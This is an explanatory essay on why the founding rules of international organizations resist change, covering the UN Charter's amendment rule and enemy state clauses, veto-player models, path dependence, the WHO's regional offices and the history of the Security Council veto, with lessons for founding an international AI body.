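# Why the founding rules of international organizations are hard to change, and what this means for an international AI body

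## Founding rules and what counts as persistence

An international organization is a body that states create by treaty to work together over many years on tasks such as keeping the peace, lending money or inspecting nuclear plants. The treaty, which may be called a charter, constitution, statute or articles of agreement, generally sets up the organization's organs, gives them powers, and determines who belongs and who votes. These founding choices can last for generations, and some have outlasted the conditions that produced them. The usual examples are the veto in the United Nations Security Council, voting shares in the International Monetary Fund, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty's 1967 cutoff, which determines who counts as a nuclear-weapon state.

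Researchers have begun to design an international AI body, and its founders would face the same choices. How much they should worry about choosing badly depends on how hard founding rules are to change, and why.

### Four kinds of founding rule

A founding rule is a rule on votes, membership, powers or amendment that states set when they create an organization or a treaty. The United Nations Charter, signed on 26 June 1945, contains all four kinds.

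| Kind of rule | What it settles | Example from the UN Charter |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Which organ has power over which matter | Under Articles 24 and 25, the Security Council has primary responsibility for peace and security, and members must carry out its decisions |
| How votes are weighted | What each vote counts for, and what majority a decision needs | Under Article 18, each member has one vote in the General Assembly, and important questions need two thirds of those voting |
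| Classes of member | Which categories exist, and who can enter them | Under Article 23, the Security Council has five permanent members, listed by name, and ten that the Assembly elects for two years |
| How the text is amended | Who must agree before the founding text can change | Under Article 108, an amendment needs two thirds of all members, including the five permanent ones |

These kinds of rule overlap. The veto is a voting rule, but only one class of member has it, and the same five states also appear in the amendment rule. Distinguishing the kinds is still useful because the amendment rule determines how hard it is to change every rule, including itself.

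### How a treaty comes to bind, and how states change it

A government that signs a treaty has usually not yet joined it. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which sets out general rules for treaties, allows signature alone to bind a state if the negotiators agree. But founding treaties commonly also require ratification, in which a state later tells the others that it accepts the treaty as binding. Many governments need their parliament's approval first, so ratification can take years, and some signatories never ratify. In the meantime, a signatory must not do anything that would defeat the treaty's purpose, unless it makes clear that it does not intend to join.

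A treaty enters into force when it begins to bind the states that have ratified it. Negotiators can choose the condition for this; if they choose none, every negotiating state has to consent first. The UN Charter required ratification by China, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States, plus a majority of the other signatories. Any one of those five could therefore have prevented the organization from coming into existence.

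Changing a treaty means repeating much of the process of making it. Articles 39 to 41 of the Vienna Convention set the default rules, which apply where a treaty has no amendment rule of its own. The parties may amend the treaty by agreement. Whoever proposes an amendment must notify all of them, and each has the right to take part in the negotiation. But the amendment does not bind a party that has not accepted it. Suppose states A, B and C have a treaty, and only A and B accept an amendment. A and B then follow the new text with each other, but each still follows the old text with C. If state D joins later, it normally follows the new text with A and B and the old text with C.

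Two or more parties can also modify the treaty among themselves without a general negotiation, if the treaty does not forbid it, the other parties keep their rights, and the change is compatible with the treaty's overall purpose. According to the legal commentary *Article 41. Agreements to modify multilateral treaties*, states may want this because amending a treaty with many parties is extremely cumbersome and sometimes seems impossible.

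Parallel versions of a treaty are tolerable when it consists of mutual promises, for example to extradite suspects. They make little sense for an organization, because a council cannot have eleven seats for one member and fifteen for the rest. Founders therefore tend to replace the default rule with their own amendment rule, as the UN Charter does in Article 108. An amendment to the Charter binds every member once two thirds of the members have voted for it in the General Assembly and two thirds have ratified it, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. Two thirds of today's 193 members means 129.

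Article 108 gives an ordinary member less protection than the default law does, since the others can change its obligations against its will. It gives a permanent member much more power. Under the default law, a state that refuses an amendment only exempts itself, but under Article 108 a permanent member that refuses blocks the amendment for all 193 members.

The Vienna Convention does not apply to treaties that predate it, so it does not formally govern the Charter. It would be the starting point for the founding treaty of a new AI body, at least among states that have joined the convention.

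### A test for persistence

Plenty of founding rules are old, and age alone is not a problem. Persistence is the survival of a founding rule despite serious demand for change and changed conditions. A rule has to meet four conditions to qualify:

1. It dates from the founding.
2. The conditions behind it have changed.
3. There is serious demand for change, in the sense that states have formally proposed it or voted for it. Recommendations from scholars are not enough.
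4. Formal change has failed, or nobody tried it because they expected a block.

Changed conditions alone have little legal effect on a treaty. Under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, a state can invoke a fundamental change of circumstances only if the parties did not foresee it, if the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and if the change radically transforms what the state still has to do. Even then, the state gains only a right to leave or suspend the treaty, not a right to change its terms.

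The condition about an expected block should require some positive evidence, such as a public refusal by a state whose consent is necessary, or an explanation from proposers of why they gave up. An attempt that nobody made leaves little trace, so without this requirement a careless researcher could assume a block wherever there is no record of an attempt.

An organization can survive while its rules change, so its survival does not count as persistence of the rules. The UN, for example, has enlarged its Economic and Social Council twice, from eighteen members to twenty-seven and then to fifty-four. A rule that survives because nobody objects to it does not count either. Since 1945, every UN member has had a seat in the General Assembly, and no government campaigns against this.

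An organization's practice can change while its founding text stays the same. This is harder to spot, and anyone who looks only at the wording will overstate how rigid the organization is. Article 23 of the United Nations Charter still assigns permanent seats to "the Republic of China" and "the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics", but the People's Republic of China has held the Chinese seat since 1971, and Russia took over the Soviet seat after Boris Yeltsin wrote to the UN in December 1991 (letter cited in Willson, 1996, *Changing The Charter*). Neither change was made by amending the Charter. *How to Reform the UN Without Amending Its Charter* (Hathaway, Mills and Zimmerman, 2024) calls change through new interpretations "nonamendment reform" and counts nine past episodes of it at the UN. Treaty law leaves some room for this, because later practice that establishes the parties' agreement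 on a treaty's meaning is taken into account when interpreting it.

### The enemy state clauses

Three articles of the United Nations Charter refer to "enemy states", meaning any state that was an enemy of any signatory during the Second World War. In practice, these are Japan, Germany and their wartime allies.

- Article 53 normally forbids regional organizations to take enforcement action without the Security Council's authorization. It makes an exception for measures against enemy states, including regional arrangements against a renewal of aggressive policy by one of them.
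- Article 107 leaves intact any action that the responsible governments took or authorized against enemy states as a result of the war.
- Article 77 mentions territories detached from enemy states as candidates for the trusteeship system, through which the UN supervised territories on their way to self-government.

Article 107 is in a chapter titled "Transitional Security Arrangements", yet the founders gave it no end date. The exception in Article 53 ends only when the governments concerned ask the UN to take over preventing further aggression.

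Romania, Colombia and the Philippines suggested removing the clauses in the 1970s, as Willson documents, and Poland's foreign minister formally proposed it in 1994. According to a draft resolution in a United Nations document of that year, Article 107 and parts of Article 53 "have for decades had no practical significance". In March 1995 the Assembly's special committee on the Charter recommended deleting them. The committee had existed since 1974 and had never proposed an amendment before.

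On 11 December 1995, the UN General Assembly declared in resolution 50/52, *Report of the Special Committee on the Charter of the UN* (1995), that the clauses "have become obsolete" and expressed its intention to start the Article 108 procedure at the "earliest appropriate future session". The resolution passed by 155 votes to none, with three abstentions. The UN had 185 members at the time, so 124 votes would have been enough to adopt the amendment itself.

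Ten years later, heads of state and government repeated this in firmer words. They wrote in the outcome document of the 2005 World Summit, the UN General Assembly's *Resolution adopted by the General Assembly*, that they "resolve to delete" the references to enemy states, but the references are still there.

The UN Charter's enemy state clauses meet every condition of the test except perhaps the last. They date from the founding, the states they target have long been UN members, and demand for deleting them was about as broad as it ever gets in the General Assembly. The last condition is in doubt because between 1995 and 2005 no state announced that it would block deletion, yet the members never put an amendment to the vote.

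The UN General Assembly pointed to "the complex process involved in amending the Charter". This is part of the explanation, but members had completed the process three times before, though the UN had fewer members then. The 1963 amendments, which enlarged the Security Council and the Economic and Social Council, came into force in under two years. Members even went through the full procedure to make a small correction. In 1965 they adopted an amendment that changed one number in Article 109 to match the enlarged Security Council, and ratification took another two and a half years.

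Another explanation is that the permanent members worry that any revision would encourage demands to reform the Security Council. Chakraborty reports this view in *What is 'enemy state' in UN Charter, which Japan wants removed*, but does not name the analysts who hold it. The claim is hard to check but not far-fetched. When Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, asked the Assembly to delete the clauses on 22 September 2026, she also asked for more permanent and non-permanent seats on the Council. On this evidence, the clauses were for decades a doubtful case of persistence, because their survival looks more like neglect than obstruction.

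That has changed. Relations between Japan and China deteriorated after November 2025, when Takaichi indicated that Japan could intervene if China attacked Taiwan. China's deputy UN ambassador told the Assembly on 28 September 2026 that China "firmly opposes" deleting the clauses and that they remain extremely relevant (Xinhua, *UN Charter "enemy state clauses" should stay*, 2026). Japan's representative answered that China had itself supported the resolutions of 1995 and 2005 (Jiji Press, *Japan Confronts China, N. Korea at U.N. over Enemy State Clauses*). *Reaffirming the "Enemy State Clauses" is essential* (Huang, 2026) reports that Russia's foreign minister has also reaffirmed the clauses' validity.

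The two governments disagree about what those resolutions did. On the Chinese side, the Global Times' *'Enemy state clauses' a mirror reflecting Tokyo's dangerous scheme* (2026) argues that the clauses stay in place until the requirements of Article 108 are met. This is correct as a point about the text, since the Assembly cannot repeal part of the Charter by calling it obsolete. Japan's better argument is about interpretation. If nearly all members, including China, agreed that the clauses had no further use, that agreement should count when anyone tries to rely on them. It would also count against the broad reading in Shao's *Why does Japan want the "Enemy State Clauses" removed?* (2026), which treats the clauses as permission for prompt action against a former aggressor without going through the Security Council. The exception in Article 53 is narrower, because it concerns action under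 regional arrangements.

Deleting the clauses now requires a ratification that China has publicly ruled out, whatever the clauses still permit. That refusal is positive evidence of a block, so the case passes the test for persistence in 2026, though it did not in 1995.

For most of this rule's life, then, almost nobody claimed a benefit from it, and it lasted anyway. Keeping a clause requires no action, while removing it requires a vote and 129 ratifications, including those of the five permanent members of the Security Council. The Charter's chapter on the Trusteeship Council is an even plainer example. In 2005 the same heads of state and government wrote that this council no longer meets, has no remaining functions and should go, but its chapter is still in the Charter too. A rule's long life is therefore not enough to show that a powerful state is defending it, and each case needs separate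 evidence of a defender.

Neglecting the clauses also caused problems later. In 1995, no member voted against declaring them obsolete. Three decades later, a permanent member had found a new use for them in a dispute the founders could not have anticipated, and it was no longer easy to delete them.

### Path dependence and critical junctures

In the study of institutions, path dependence is a process in which early choices make later departures from them harder or less likely. The enemy state clauses are a weak example, since hardly anything came to depend on them. But removing them did become harder, because the number of ratifications required, two thirds of UN members, rose from 34 with the original 51 members to 129 today.

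A critical juncture, such as the San Francisco conference, is a short period when choices are unusually open and have lasting effects. Delegates signed the Charter while the war against Japan was still going on, when special rules for enemy states were easy to justify. After that, anyone who wanted different rules had to amend the Charter under Article 108.

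## Why founding rules last: rival explanations and the World Health Organization's regional offices

The enemy state clauses stayed in the UN Charter for decades although almost nobody wanted them. Other founding rules have members who want to keep them and members who want them gone. Political scientists have offered five explanations of why such rules last:

1. The amendment rule gives the states that benefit from a founding rule the power to block its removal.
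2. Early winners use their position to gain more power, so reformers face stronger opponents each time.
3. Members build investments and habits around the rule, which makes leaving it more expensive.
4. The rule still serves its members well enough.
5. Decision-makers overvalue what they already have, or search too little for alternatives.

More than one of these explanations can be true of the same rule, but founders should take different precautions depending on which matters most. They can write easier amendment rules if the existing kind are the main obstacle. Easier rules may not help much if the main obstacle is early winners, and founders should then worry more about who gets control of budgets and appointments in the first few years.

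### Vetoes and the range of stable policies

The political scientist George Tsebelis calls the actors who have to agree to a change "veto players". *Why is change so slow?* (Hosli and Dörfler, 2017) applies his idea to the UN. A state can be a veto player because the UN Charter names it, like the Security Council's permanent members, but voting thresholds create veto players too. If a change needs two thirds of the votes, any group with more than a third can block it, which at the UN means 65 of the 193 members.

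A small example shows how vetoes keep a policy in place. Suppose three states must choose a policy, which can be any number on a line. State A wants 0, B wants 4 and C wants 10, and each prefers policies closer to its own number.

Suppose the existing policy is 7 and any change requires unanimity. A and B want a lower number and C wants a higher one, so each side refuses a change that would make it worse off, and the policy stays at 7. The same reasoning applies to every number from 0 to 10. Only a policy outside that range can change. If it were 12, for instance, all three states would prefer 10.

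Under majority rule, two states are enough to change the policy. If the policy is at 7, A and B can agree to lower it to 5. If it is at 2, B and C can agree to raise it to 3. Such changes can continue until the policy reaches 4, which is the only stable policy because A and B oppose any increase and B and C oppose any reduction.

Now add two members: D, which wants 2, and E, which wants 13.

| Votes needed for a change | Stable policies with A, B and C | Stable policies with A, B, C, D and E |
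|---|---|---|
| All | 0 to 10 | 0 to 13 |
| Two thirds | 4 | 2 to 10 |
| More than half | 4 | 4 |

Adding D makes no difference under unanimity, because D's preference lies between those of A and C. Adding E widens the stable range, because E refuses any reduction from 11 or 12, which the others would have accepted. Under unanimity, a newcomer can never narrow the range, because it adds a possible refusal and removes none.

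A veto for one state protects only policies on that state's side of the middle position. If A, B and C decide by majority but the majority must include C, every policy from 4 to 10 is stable. C can then keep any gain above the middle position, however much A and B dislike it.

A fixed two-thirds rule also becomes harder to satisfy as membership grows. Hosli and Dörfler use a measure by the sociologist James Coleman, the probability that a proposal passes if every member decides by tossing a coin. For two thirds of 51 members, the UN's original size, the probability is about 1.2%. For two thirds of 193 members, it is less than two in a million, before counting the permanent members' veto. Because governments don't vote at random and often vote in blocs, the measure shows how demanding a rule is but can't be used to predict whether a particular reform will pass.

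The example with the line also leaves out side deals. A and B could offer C something else in return for moving from 7 to 5, so a veto often makes change harder without ruling it out.

Founders often deliberately make the rules hard to change, even for themselves, because they cannot tell who will have the majority later. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, points out that this rigidity also makes some cooperation possible, because members can rely on a promise that nobody can easily withdraw.

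### Early winners and the cost of leaving

Veto holders can expand their influence as well as block change. In *The path-dependent design of international organizations*, Hanrieder (2014) describes power-driven path dependence, in which early winners use their position to keep and strengthen it. She assumes that states and officials care about both their influence in an organization and how well it works. In one of her examples, the Lisbon Treaty provided for a smaller European Commission, but in 2013 the governments decided to keep one commissioner per country until 2019. Hanrieder argues that their concern for influence outweighed efficiency.

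A new head of an organization typically arrives promising reform, with a few years to deliver it. The reform needs the cooperation of people who can block it and who would be content if nothing changed. The reformer wins their support by giving them money or authority, so the next reformer faces stronger opponents. Hanrieder draws a parallel from Fritz Scharpf's work on German federalism. The federal government repeatedly won the states' support for national policies by making permanent concessions, and its share of total revenue fell from 53% in 1970 to 48% in 1983.

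Capoccia notes a related advantage. Incumbents who can decide when a reform comes up can delay, steer or prevent it.

A rule can also become entrenched without a powerful defender. Pierson defines path dependence through "increasing returns", meaning that each step along a path makes further steps along it more likely. He illustrates this with an urn that contains one red and one black ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back along with another of the same colour. If the first ball is red, the chance of drawing red next rises from one half to two thirds. The proportions eventually settle down, but nobody can predict where, and the early draws affect the result most. An extra black ball cuts the chance of red from 67% to 50% when the urn holds two red and one black, but only from 80% to 79% when it holds 80 red and 20 black.

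Pierson takes from the economist Brian Arthur four conditions under which technologies behave like this, and they apply to institutions too:

- Setting up an alternative is expensive.
- People have learned how to work with the existing arrangement.
- The arrangement is more useful to each member when the others use it as well.
- People expect it to last, so they adapt to it, which helps it last.

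A badly designed public institution seldom faces a rival that can take over its members, whereas a firm with a bad product may lose its customers to a competitor. It is also hard to work out which part of a political institution is causing a problem. Politicians would bear the burden of switching now, but the benefits may arrive after they have left office.

Pierson also treats political authority as a separate source of increasing returns, because those who make the rules can change them in their own favour. His account therefore overlaps with Hanrieder's. But power-driven path dependence requires a group of winners who would lose from reform, whereas the burden of leaving falls on everyone who has adapted to a rule, including members who would choose differently if they were starting afresh.

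### Rules that still work, and decision-makers who dislike losses

A rule may also last because it is useful. Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, in *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (2001), argue that states deliberately design institutions to solve problems of cooperation, adjust them as circumstances change, and in the long run abandon those that do not benefit them. States can also take an issue elsewhere if they have an alternative. For example, the countries that generate most patents moved intellectual property from the World Intellectual Property Organization to the World Trade Organization (WTO), which had better ways to enforce the rules.

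Koremenos and colleagues allow for slow adjustment. They acknowledge that Japan and Germany played modest roles in the UN because they could not reverse the 1944–45 decision that excluded them from permanent seats. A delay therefore does not refute their account, but the account is hard to test because it does not specify when a useless rule should be gone. Pierson advises treating usefulness as a hypothesis and checking it against the history, since a rule may have begun by accident, or the advantage that led founders to choose it may have disappeared.

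The last explanation does not assume that decision-makers calculate well. Fioretos (2011), in *Historical Institutionalism in International Relations*, argues that people weigh a reform against what they would lose from the old arrangement, so a slightly better alternative does not persuade them. Jupille, Mattli and Snidal, in a 2013 book, start from bounded rationality, the idea that people have limited information and foresight. On this view, decision-makers settle for something good enough, and change tends to be piecemeal.

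There is some quantitative evidence that heads of government are loss averse. Gould and Rablen (2024), in *Are World Leaders Loss Averse?*, cite estimates that people on average weigh losses 1.8 to 2 times as heavily as equal gains. Suppose a measure is certain to pass and will bring a country either a gain or an equal loss. A leader who weighs both equally will welcome it if the chance of a gain is above one half. A leader who counts losses double will want that chance to be above two thirds, and so has more reason to insist on voting rules that make blocking easy.

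Gould and Rablen used the voting rule that European Union leaders agreed on in 2007 for the Council of Ministers to estimate how loss averse those leaders were. Under this qualified majority rule, a proposal passes if it is supported by 55% of member states with 65% of the EU's population, or if no more than three countries vote against it. Gould and Rablen modelled the rule as the result of a bargain and calculated that, to choose it, the leaders would have had to weigh losses well over twice as heavily as equal gains.

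This is only indirect evidence, because it depends on a model in which governments vote independently and possible gains and losses are the same size. If voters punish a leader for an unwelcome European law more than they reward a welcome one, even an unbiased leader has good reason to prefer blocking power. The study is also about how leaders choose rules, not why they keep them.

Loss aversion does not always protect existing institutions either. *Bad versus good enough* argues that decision-makers rejected the EU's rule-of-law mission in Kosovo, although it was suitable, and set up a separate court, the Kosovo Specialist Chambers, because they focused on losses and past failures. Unless researchers say in advance which loss will matter most to decision-makers, loss aversion can explain both keeping an institution and replacing it.

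Taken separately, the five explanations lead to different expectations:

| Explanation | What to expect if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Vetoes under the amendment rule | Identifiable members with a right to block refuse an amendment | The rule survives even though changing it needs no amendment |
| Early winners | The winners gain authority over time, even from reforms with other aims | The winners lose authority, but the rule survives |
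| Costs of leaving | Members who would now choose differently still oppose change | Members accept large transition costs, but reform fails anyway |
| Usefulness | The rule changes once it stops serving its purpose | Members agree that the rule defeats its purpose, but it stays |
| Loss aversion and limited search | Decision-makers overlook or reject changes that would benefit them | Opponents of change see correctly that they would lose |

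### How the WHO's regions became nearly autonomous

Hanrieder tests her account on the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, whose constitution dates from 1946. The WHO has six regional organizations. Each has an office run by a regional director and a committee of member states that in practice chooses the director. The regional offices run most of the WHO's work in countries, with little oversight from headquarters in Geneva. According to Hanrieder, no other UN organization gives its regions as much autonomy.

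An agency that advises health ministries needs some presence in the field, so it is easy to see why the World Health Organization has regional offices. But evaluators complained that these offices used scarce money without achieving much in the countries they served, and that politics rather than need determined who got the money.

The arrangement goes back to the Pan American Sanitary Bureau, which had been the health agency of most American states since 1902. When governments met in 1946 to found the WHO, Britain and France wanted regional offices that would do little more than supply information and advice. The United States proposed an autonomous bureau for the Americas and dependent offices everywhere else. Members of the Pan American bureau made up 20 of the 51 delegations, and those that wanted to preserve it formed a bloc large enough to stop the WHO from absorbing it.

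The delegates compromised in Article 54 of the WHO constitution, which states that the bureau shall "in due course be integrated with the Organization", by mutual consent. The text was stricter for the other regions, whose organizations were to be integral parts of the WHO. The WHO's Executive Board was to appoint each regional director in agreement with the regional committee.

The WHO could not start work until 26 states had ratified its constitution. The founders expected this to take months, but it took until April 1948, partly because of the Cold War. The bureau added to the delay by advising its members not to ratify until it had a final agreement with the WHO. Meanwhile, its new director, Fred Soper, raised money to make the bureau too big for the WHO to absorb. The WHO had only a small interim commission to negotiate with him, and it reluctantly accepted an agreement under which the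 bureau became its office for the Americas but kept its independence. The WHO's leaders thought this violated the constitution. The agreement was still in force when Hanrieder wrote.

The other regions copied the Americas. By 1952 each had its own organization, whose committee chose the regional director, and the WHO's Executive Board merely confirmed the choice. The regional directors also prepared the regional budgets, so governments that needed assistance turned to them first. In 1950, under pressure from the regional offices, the WHO raised regional allocations by 20%. Poorer members now had a reason to defend the regions. New Zealand in 1956, Australia in 1958 and Ireland in 1964 proposed giving central bodies more say in appointing regional directors, but all three proposals failed.

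Halfdan Mahler, the WHO's director-general from 1973 to 1988, made the regions stronger while trying to get poor countries to move money from expensive hospitals to primary health care, meaning basic services and prevention in local communities. He could reach those countries only through the regional offices, whose directors did not depend on him for their jobs. So during the 1970s he let them allocate their budgets and fellowships freely and appoint nearly all their own staff. He wrote in 1975 that their responsibilities would have to grow "however risky this may appear at first sight".

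The regional offices kept the new powers and did little for primary health care. In 1987 Mahler told the WHO's members that they too often treated decentralization as "a blank cheque for pocket money". The American and Guyanese members of the Executive Board proposed that the director-general nominate regional directors. The United States paid more into the budget than any other member, but the Board did not agree on the proposal.

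Gro Harlem Brundtland, a former prime minister of Norway, tried again when she became director-general in 1998. She had the backing of the WHO's donors and called her plan "One WHO". By November 1998 she had reorganized headquarters, grouping more than 50 programmes into nine clusters, replacing nearly all the top staff and moving about 750 of some 1,200 employees to new assignments. She also wanted headquarters and the regions to prepare a single budget together, and wanted control over appointments in individual countries.

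This part of the plan mostly failed. The regional offices hardly took part in the joint budgeting, and Africa's regional budget barely changed. Brundtland announced in 2002 that she would not seek a second term, and some observers suspected that the regional problem contributed to her decision.

### Direction as evidence

Almost any of the five explanations could account for the regions merely keeping the powers they had in 1952, so Hanrieder's argument depends on the direction of change. The WHO changed a good deal between 1948 and 2010. Changes that favoured the regions lasted, while attempts to strengthen headquarters failed. Under Brundtland's successor, Jong-Wook Lee, the WHO adopted the principle that about 70% of spending should go to regions and countries. In 2010 Margaret Chan, then director-general, allowed regional directors to appoint staff of the highest professional grade as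 well.

The regions' steady growth is not conclusive evidence, because constant outside pressure could also have produced it. After decolonization, many countries that needed assistance joined, and the regional offices distributed it. Hanrieder therefore also asks whether reformers intended the result, and whether attempts to reverse it failed even with powerful backing. Mahler wanted better primary care, not six stronger regional offices, and he publicly regretted the result. The 1987 proposal failed despite the support of the largest contributor. These facts count against the view that the regions grew simply because leaders or powerful states wanted them to.

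### How well the explanations fit

The veto explanation fits the Americas well, because under Article 54 the Pan American Sanitary Bureau could not lose its independence without its own consent. It fits the other five regions poorly, because the constitution already let the Executive Board appoint their directors. The proposals of the 1950s and 1960s tried to apply the text without amending it. Deadlock on the Board, and later the regional offices' ability to ignore instructions, stopped them.

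This makes the WHO an unusual case of persistence. In five of the six regions, a practice that developed in the first few years replaced the written founding rule and proved hard to remove. The European hold on the top post of the International Monetary Fund also rests on practice. This is awkward for founders, because a well-drafted clause did not protect them from an organization that already had money and allies when the new one began work.

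The disruption of changing an established arrangement probably played some part, since health ministries had built their relations with the WHO around the regional offices. But Brundtland reorganized headquarters within months despite enormous disruption there. She failed to change the regional offices, whose directors had their own electoral base. This suggests that the directors' power was the bigger obstacle, although moving authority away from the regions might also have been more disruptive than reorganizing offices in Geneva.

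Limited foresight does not explain much here, because Mahler saw the risk and reformers proposed specific alternatives at least five times. The regional directors and the governments they assisted would have lost from centralization, which is enough to explain their opposition without psychological bias.

The usefulness explanation is harder to dismiss. Evaluators thought the structure made the WHO less effective, and several members agreed. But it worked well enough for many recipient governments, which got money and advice from an office they could influence, and some of their officials later got jobs there. Koremenos and colleagues could reply that a structure survives if it serves enough members. But if that means the members who can block reform, their account becomes very similar to Hanrieder's. The two accounts differ only if "useful" means helping the organization achieve its common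 purpose, and the WHO's regional structure fits that version of the explanation poorly.

A single case cannot show how common this pattern is, and Hanrieder herself calls the WHO an extreme case of decentralization. She does point to UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, where long-established departments extended their control to local offices when the organization decentralized. The WHO's own history also allows a small comparison. Hardly anyone fought to preserve the other regional health bodies that existed in 1946, including bureaus of the old League of Nations health organization, while the body backed by a large group of states survived. This fits Hanrieder's account, but the bodies differed in too many other ways to isolate the cause.

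The case also does not show how much pressure the regional structure could withstand. When Hanrieder wrote, no coalition of major powers had threatened to leave the WHO unless it centralized, and she accepts that such a threat might have worked. The evidence that regional power kept growing is also weaker for the period after Mahler. Brundtland's reform did not give the regions more authority, Lee's 70% principle was partly an aspiration, and Chan's reasons are unknown.

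### Is this a separate theory?

Pierson, Fioretos and Hanrieder all draw on historical institutionalism, an approach that explains institutions by the order of past events and their lasting effects. Critics object that it borrows its account of human behaviour from rival theories. A post on the blog Duck of Minerva concedes that the approach lacks what many would consider a coherent core.

Nexon (2012), in *Historical Institutionalism and International Relations*, makes this point against Fioretos, although he is sympathetic to the approach. Fioretos tries to distinguish it from rational choice theory, in which people compare the future results of their options, by saying that people also weigh what they would lose from past arrangements. Nexon replies that a rational person does this anyway. He imagines a couple who have spent $2,500 on plans for a house extension. They should ignore that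 money when they decide whether to build, since it is gone either way, but they can rationally count the loss of the garden that the extension would cover. Similarly, a state that would lose influence through a reform has an ordinary reason to oppose it. Fioretos's account of behaviour then differs from rational choice theory only when people are swayed by money they cannot recover or by how the options are presented, which is little basis for a separate theory.

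Nexon defends the approach by arguing that it never needed its own psychology. In Nexon's view, it contributes by showing how the order of events, feedback and local context change what people can do, whether they are calculating or following norms. Hanrieder goes further and accepts a borrowed psychology. She assumes that officials and governments are rational and want to keep their influence, and she uses history to explain how they got it.

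The WHO case supports this defence. The regional directors' power to resist, and their good reason to use it, could explain Brundtland's difficulties in 1998. But explaining where that power came from requires going back to Mahler's concessions, the practices of 1948 to 1952, and a bureau founded in 1902. The criticism still has some force, because someone who believes in rational design could give the same explanation without calling it historical institutionalism.

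## A veto that covers its own repeal: the Security Council

The WHO's constitution did little to help its regional directors keep their powers, but the UN Charter protects those of the Security Council's five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). Article 27 lets each of them veto the Council's decisions, and Article 108 lets each of them block any amendment to the Charter, including one that would remove or weaken the veto.

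### From Dumbarton Oaks to San Francisco

The League of Nations, which the UN replaced, gave every member a veto. *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes* (James, 2023) counts as many as 15 members with a veto in the League's Council and 58 in its Assembly. After Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931, it vetoed a resolution condemning the invasion and left the League.

The American officials who planned a successor to the League of Nations wanted fewer vetoes. In December 1943 the secretary of state, Cordell Hull, sent President Roosevelt a draft under which procedural questions would need a simple majority and most other questions two thirds. Decisions on disputes and the use of force would need either three quarters of the votes or the agreement of all four permanent members, which at that stage were the United States, the United Kingdom, the Soviet Union and China. A state involved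 in a dispute would have to abstain.

The four governments then argued mainly about the duty to abstain. They met at Dumbarton Oaks, an estate in Washington, between August and October 1944. The Soviet ambassador, Andrei Gromyko, insisted there that a permanent member must be able to veto action even in its own disputes. The published proposals left the voting procedure open.

The leaders of all four powers wanted a veto in nearly all cases other than disputes to which they were parties, so James rejects the popular account that Stalin forced it on reluctant Americans. The Soviet Union cared more about abstaining in those disputes because it expected to have few friends on the Council, while the United States and Britain expected many. Roosevelt also had doubts about abstaining, and in January 1945 he worried aloud that the Council might take up a quarrel between the United States and Mexico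 without an American vote.

Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin agreed on the Security Council's voting rules at Yalta in February 1945. Under the Yalta formula, a party to a dispute must abstain when the Council deals with the peaceful settlement of that dispute. But it may vote, and therefore veto, when the Council decides on sanctions or force.

The smaller states first got to debate the veto at the San Francisco conference, which opened on 25 April. Australia's delegates described the argument in a cable to their government, *Forde and Evatt to Chifley* (Forde and Evatt, 1945). Herbert Evatt was willing to accept a veto on sanctions for the sake of unity among the great powers, but saw no good reason for one on peaceful settlement. It would let a great power with no part in a dispute prevent the Council from helping to settle it, even if the ten other Council members and all the parties wanted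 that help. Fourteen countries supported Evatt, and five supported the four sponsoring governments. France and South Africa went along with the sponsors' formula to keep the great powers united.

Evatt also said that the great powers had "a right of veto in perpetuity" because they could veto every future change to the Charter.

On 22 May the smaller states handed the sponsors a questionnaire on what the Yalta formula meant. It had 22 questions according to the Australian cable and 23 according to James. The veto did not apply to procedural matters, so in question 19 they asked who would decide whether a matter was procedural.

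The sponsors disagreed. On 1 June the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, announced that the veto covered even the discussion of a dispute. Harry Hopkins, an American envoy, raised this with Stalin in Moscow five days later, and Stalin gave way, calling the matter insignificant. The sponsors then answered the questionnaire by restating the draft article. On Question 19, they expected that the Council would rarely have to decide whether a matter was procedural, but said the veto would apply to that decision too. A permanent member could thus veto the classification of a matter as procedural and then veto the matter itself.

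Tom Connally, a senator in the American delegation, told the delegates that they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but also that they had torn up the Charter. He ripped a copy to pieces in front of them. The committee approved the veto on 20 June by 30 votes to 2, with 15 abstentions.

Harry Truman, who had become president in April, later wrote that "without such a veto no arrangement would have passed the Senate."

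### Could the founders have chosen otherwise?

James calls the vetoes "evitable" because their number, holders and scope were not settled until late in the negotiations. Before the conference, France signalled that it would not take a permanent seat, which would have left four vetoes. For a while Roosevelt wanted Brazil to have one, and Stalin would have preferred only two. Less than three weeks before the Charter was signed, it was still in doubt whether a veto could block discussion of a dispute.

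This is good evidence about the details, but James concedes that there would have been no UN without at least three vetoes, for the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union. The case is clearest for the Soviet Union, since Stalin personally refused even to have it abstain in disputes to which it was a party.

It is less clear that the United States would have stayed out without a veto. James suggests that the Americans might have managed without one if action against them had required a large majority in a Council full of their friends. Truman's remark points the other way, but it comes from a memoir of 1955. The Senate approved the Charter by 89 votes to 2, so 28 of those 89 senators could have voted no without defeating it. But that Charter included a veto, and we don't know how many more senators would have opposed one that didn't. Truman had good reason to take the risk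 seriously, because the Senate had already kept the United States out of the League. Senators had objected to the commitment to defend other members' territory, even though the United States would have had a veto in the League.

Evatt tried to get a Charter with the same veto but an easier amendment rule. According to US State Department minutes, his proposal on the amendment procedure was due to come before the conference's subcommittee on amendments. But a veto that two thirds of the members could later repeal would have done little to reassure Stalin or a suspicious senator. The great powers probably would not have joined without some protection against repeal.

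### Articles 27 and 108, step by step

The Council now has 15 members with one vote each. Under Article 27, a decision goes through up to three steps:

1. If the matter is procedural, any nine votes are enough and nobody has a veto.
2. If it is not procedural, the proposal needs nine votes, and a permanent member can defeat it by voting against.
3. If the decision concerns the peaceful settlement of a dispute, the parties to the dispute must abstain. They have no such duty when the Council decides on sanctions or force, so a permanent member can veto these measures against itself.

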